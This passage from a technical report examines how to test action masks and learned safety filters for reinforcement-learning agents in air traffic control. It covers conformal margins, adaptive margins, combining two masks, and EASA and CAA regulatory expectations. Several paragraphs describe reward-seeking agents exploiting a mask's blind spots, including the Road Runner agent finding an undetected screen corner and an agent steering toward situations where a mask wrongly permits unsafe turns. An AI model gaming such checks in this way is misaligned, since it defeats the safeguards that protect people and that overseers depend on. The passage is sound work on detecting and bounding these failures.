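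The calculation for a whole flight assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful. If a mask's estimate of an aircraft's descent rate is wrong, it will probably be wrong again 12 seconds later. This clustering alone would make the 14 percent figure too high, because the same number of errors would fall in fewer flights. It also means that 150 steps from one flight provide less evidence than 150 independent tests.

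Training can make mask errors much more common. A masked agent can gain reward from an unsafe action only where the mask wrongly permits it. Suppose the mask wrongly permits a turn that shortens the route enough to earn an extra point, but leads to a loss of separation 5 percent of the time, with a penalty of 10 points. On average the turn gains $1 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ points, so training makes the agent more likely to take it. If the agent can also steer into the situations where the mask makes this mistake, it may take the turn on most flights, even if the mask was wrong in only 0.1 percent of tests with random traffic.

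The Road Runner agent did something similar when it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger. A larger penalty would help in the aircraft example, since with a 100-point penalty the turn loses 4 points on average. But the agent would learn this only by causing losses of separation in training.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) explains that the mix of states and actions changes as the policy interacts with its environment, so earlier data is not a fair sample of later data. Testers should therefore evaluate the mask together with the final agent, with the agent's learning switched off, and repeat the tests after retraining either one.

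Testers can also train a second agent to look for unsafe actions that the mask permits, much as Saunders and colleagues did when they rewarded an agent for entering the forbidden zone in Pong. This doesn't produce an error rate, but it can find mistakes that random tests would almost never find.

### Conformal margins for learned filters

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a safety margin. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies it to a learned filter for a simulated car. The filter estimates how close the car would come to a collision or the edge of the road if a learned backup policy took over. When the estimate for the main controller's next move is too close, the backup policy drives instead. This is a form of replacement, but a mask could apply the same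 test to every action.

To set the margin, the researchers run the backup policy from situations they didn't use in training. For each situation, they record how much the filter overestimated safety, counting an underestimate as zero. With $n$ situations and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest overestimate.

Suppose a filter for aircraft predicts the closest distance between two aircraft after a turn. With 99 test situations and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is the 95th smallest overestimate. If that is 1.2 nautical miles, the filter permits a turn only when it predicts a distance of more than 6.2 miles. In a new situation, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the true distance will be no more than 1.2 miles below the prediction.

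The guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate, as long as the test situations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probabilities.

Even then, the guarantee allows errors in up to 5 percent of all situations, including those in which the filter forbids the turn. If the filter permits the turn in only one situation in ten, all the errors could fall in those situations, and up to half of the permitted turns could be unsafe. The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. If a mask applied it to each of 200 clearances, an average of up to ten predictions per decision could exceed the margin, and a reward-seeking agent might favour the clearances with those errors.

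Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can break the exchangeability assumption. A filter with a larger margin intervenes earlier, so the car enters different states from those used to calculate the margin.

They therefore add a second stage. They run the complete system from $N$ new starting states and count the number $k$ of runs that end in failure. The probability that another run stays safe then follows a Beta$(N-k,\,k+1)$ distribution. If $k = 0$, there is a 95 percent chance that this probability is above $0.05^{1/N}$, which gives the $3/N$ rule again, now for whole runs.

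Counting whole runs avoids the problem of dependent steps, since only the starting states have to be independent. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1 percent per flight would take 3,000 simulated flights without a failure. At 30 minutes each, those flights add up to 1,500 simulated hours. Pepper and colleagues report a simulation speed of 50 times real time for one sector, and at that speed the flights would take 30 hours of computing. The bound still depends on starting states that match real traffic and on an accurate simulator.

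In the experiment, the car had to overtake a slower vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. Without a filter, it hit another vehicle or left the road in 46 percent of 50 trials. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters that differed only in their random starting weights and set $\alpha$ to 0.06.

| Filter | Margin | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
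| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |

The filter with the largest margin had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues think it switched to the backup policy too often, in situations unlike those the policy had trained on. Widening a margin therefore does not always make a system safer, because false prohibitions can cause accidents if the backup policy is unreliable.

A combination of all five filters had violations in 4 percent of trials when it could reselect the safest one at each step. The combination protected the car from the worst filter but did no better than the best one.

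Fifty trials are too few to establish a low failure rate. Filter 3 failed once, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 9 percent on its failure rate. Even that bound is optimistic if someone picks filter 3 because it did best of the five, so they would have to test it again on new trials.

Conformal methods can also allow for uncertainty about the current state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* links each set of states the agent might be in to a set of permitted actions, so the shield doesn't have to rely on the single most likely state. But the number of possible sets doubles with each additional class the perception system can report. Ten classes give 1,023 non-empty sets, and 20 give more than a million. The method also needs a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment and carefully collected test data.

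### Adjusting the margin during use

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, avoid the assumption of exchangeability by adjusting the margin as the system runs. After each step, the program checks whether the filter's last estimate was too optimistic by more than the margin. It then updates the error rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to set the next margin:

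$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger margin. For the simulated car in their first experiment, the target $\alpha$ was 0.2 and the learning rate $\lambda$ was 0.05. An error therefore lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, and a correct estimate raises it by 0.01. The two effects balance when one estimate in five is wrong, which is the target rate.

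The average error rate over $T$ steps differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is 0.2, this is $17/T$. The guarantee would allow errors on up to 31 percent of steps in a 150-step flight and up to 21 percent over 1,700 steps.

Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits errors only on average over the long run, so several can occur in a row. The method needs some early errors as feedback, and it checks each of the filter's estimates largely against the filter's estimate one step later. If the filter never detects a certain danger, the program may therefore never record an error. The method also does not certify that the backup policy is safe.

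The experiments compared the method with a filter that used a fixed threshold. In the first task, a car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, which took about 600 steps. In the second, a car with more complex movement had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as it could. The table shows averages for a target error rate of 0.2. A step counts as unsafe if the filter's own safety estimate is too low, whether or not the car hits anything.

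| | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, unsafe steps | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| First task with random speed and steering errors, unsafe steps | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Second task, unsafe steps | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |
| Second task, goals reached | 5.92 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

The adaptive margin reduced unsafe steps in every case, but in the second task the car reached about 80 percent fewer goals with either filter. The backup policy drove the car for more than 400 of the 1,000 steps. Some of these interventions were probably unnecessary, but the results can't show how many, because the car never took the moves the filter rejected.

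*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that adapts to new data. The agent therefore has to explore actions outside the permitted set as well as inside it, which means trading safety against exploration. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) separates growing the safe region from certifying it. If the system leaves the region, the program ends or resets the run, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with an aircraft in flight.

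### Requiring two masks to agree

Designers can also combine a written mask with a learned one and permit only the actions that both permit. The share of unsafe actions that get through is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{written misses}) \times P(\text{learned misses} \mid \text{written misses}).$$

Suppose the written mask misses 2 percent of unsafe actions and the learned mask misses 5 percent. If their errors are independent, together they miss $0.02 \times 0.05$, or 0.1 percent. If the learned mask misses half of the unsafe actions that the written mask misses, together they miss 1 percent. If it misses all of them, together they miss 2 percent and the learned mask adds no protection.

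Errors are likely to coincide when both masks depend on the same information. For example, if both use a trajectory prediction that overestimates how fast another aircraft will descend, both may permit a climb through its path. Errors can also coincide if people labelled the training data by applying the written rules. Designers therefore can't establish the 0.1 percent figure by measuring each mask's error rate separately and multiplying the two. They have to test the masks together, again on about 3,000 unsafe actions, and at least one mask has to block each action.

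Combining the masks can increase false prohibitions. If the written mask blocks 4 percent of acceptable actions and the learned mask blocks 10 percent, together they block between 10 and 14 percent, or 13.6 percent if their errors are independent. The table shows how often the combined masks would leave no acceptable clearance, assuming that errors on different clearances are also independent.

| Acceptable clearances available | Chance that the masks block all of them |
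|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.005% |

The risk is therefore greatest in heavy traffic, when few clearances are acceptable. It may be higher than the figures in the table, because an error on one heading often occurs on neighbouring headings too.

Two masks applied together can also leave no permitted action, even when each permits several on its own. For example, a hand-written mask might permit only left turns because there is traffic on the right, while a mask learned from controllers who usually turned right forbids every left turn.

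A shield always leaves at least one safe action, but adding a learned mask can undo that guarantee. In the cliff example, a car at speed 3 with five free cells has to brake. If the learned mask forbids braking, the car has no permitted action. Designers can preserve the guarantee by ignoring the learned mask whenever it would block every action the shield permits.

An ordinary written mask has no such guarantee. In the example above, ignoring the learned mask would leave only the written one, with its 2 percent miss rate. That rate may be higher in the difficult situations where the masks conflict. The alternative is to alert a human controller, who needs enough time to understand the situation and act.

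### What aviation regulators ask for

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) bases its expectations of AI systems partly on how much they do without people. An agent that recommends clearances to a controller would probably be Level 1 (assistance). One that issues them under human oversight would be Level 2, and one that works with little or no human intervention would be Level 3.

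The agency wants evidence in proportion to the risk, but the paper sets no numerical error rate. Applicants should state the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it works safely in them, including in abnormal and edge cases. If the system learns from data, they should explain how they selected and labelled the data and why it is representative. After deployment, they have to watch for declining performance and changes in the incoming data.

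These demands are easier to meet with a hand-written mask. EASA notes that it can be difficult to describe a learning system's behaviour fully in requirements, as developers do for conventional software. A check on the 5-mile minimum corresponds directly to a requirement, but for a mask learned from controllers' vetoes, an applicant would probably have to document which traffic the controllers saw and how the developers settled disagreements.

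EASA also says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. This applies to tools that aviation organisations use, not to agents that control traffic, but similar reasoning could favour an agent with an independent mask. The safety case could then rely more on evidence about the mask and less on evidence about the agent. A mask trained in the same simulator as the agent would be a weaker check, because an error in the simulator could cause faults in both.

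Much of the European guidance is still provisional. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers Level 1 and 2 machine learning and states that it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance. According to the paper, high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods, which would include written rules. EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

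In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a new version that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. The consultation closed on August 12. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) describes plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply these specifications to the rules for individual areas of aviation.

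British guidance is at an earlier stage. The UK CAA's *Building Trust in AI* (2024) sets out five principles for AI and autonomy. The CAA's *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a letter to government ministers, explains that the regulator applies its existing rules to AI by looking at outcomes. The CAA plans to publish initial AI guidance early in 2027.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study in safety assurance, finds no established route for putting such an agent into live UK airspace, even as an adviser. It describes a hypothetical trial in which an agent recommends clearances and a controller decides whether to issue them. One concern is that radar data could become incomplete or out of date without the agent or the controller detecting it. A mask that used the same data would make the same mistake as the agent.

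The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) writes that it can't yet prescribe how to resolve the problems of AI without "architectural mitigation", which presumably means protection provided by other parts of the system. A hand-written mask around a learned agent could provide some of that protection. The regulator also wants safety cases to include the uncertainty in any risk estimate, so an applicant should report an upper bound on a mask's error rate, not just the rate measured in tests.

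### The Machine Basic Training assessment

An assessment by professional controllers can add to such figures, as the tests of Hawk described earlier show. Carvell and colleagues adapted the tests from a five-month course for new controllers at NATS, which manages the UK's en route traffic. The assessment, called Machine Basic Training, covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not radio communication or human factors.

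Developers can practise on about 30 exercises set in a fictional sector, but the assessment exercises stay hidden. Each agent controls three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches, grades each skill on a four-point scale and explains the grades in a report. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in all four skills to pass.

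As a consistency check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

The researchers also replayed trainees' instructions in their simulator and compared the flight paths with those from the college's own simulator. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In each exercise, at least 92 percent of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles and 500 feet of the original paths.

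Besides the rule-based Hawk, they assessed Falcon, which uses an optimisation algorithm to plan each aircraft's route. The table shows which skills the assessor judged satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

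Hawk improved after its developers changed its rules in response to the instructors' comments, for example to detect conflicts earlier. If the August exercises were the same as those in January, some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

The reports record no loss of separation for Falcon, or for Hawk in August. This is weak statistical evidence, because with no failures in three runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of runs with a loss of separation is $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63 percent. Within 90 minutes of traffic, the instructors also noticed problems that a count of separation losses would have missed, including Hawk's unsafe clearance and its failures to ensure separation. A statistical test of a mask can miss such problems too if it counts only losses of separation as errors.

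Neither agent uses reinforcement learning. If instructors assessed a masked agent in the same way, they would see only the clearances it issued with the mask on, not the dangerous ones that the mask permitted but the agent didn't choose. Retraining could lead the agent to issue those. The instructors would also miss most false prohibitions, unless the agent did something visibly odd because the mask had blocked a better option. They couldn't tell whether a safe run was due to a good policy or to a mask that kept stopping a bad one.

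Testers could answer some of these questions by recording every clearance the mask permitted at each decision and how often it blocked the agent's first choice. Instructors could then judge a random sample of permitted clearances that the agent hadn't used. Judging 3,000 would take about four hours at five seconds each. If none were unsafe, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of unsafe clearances among those permitted would be 0.1 percent. The clearances would have to come from many exercises, because those from a single run all involve the same traffic.
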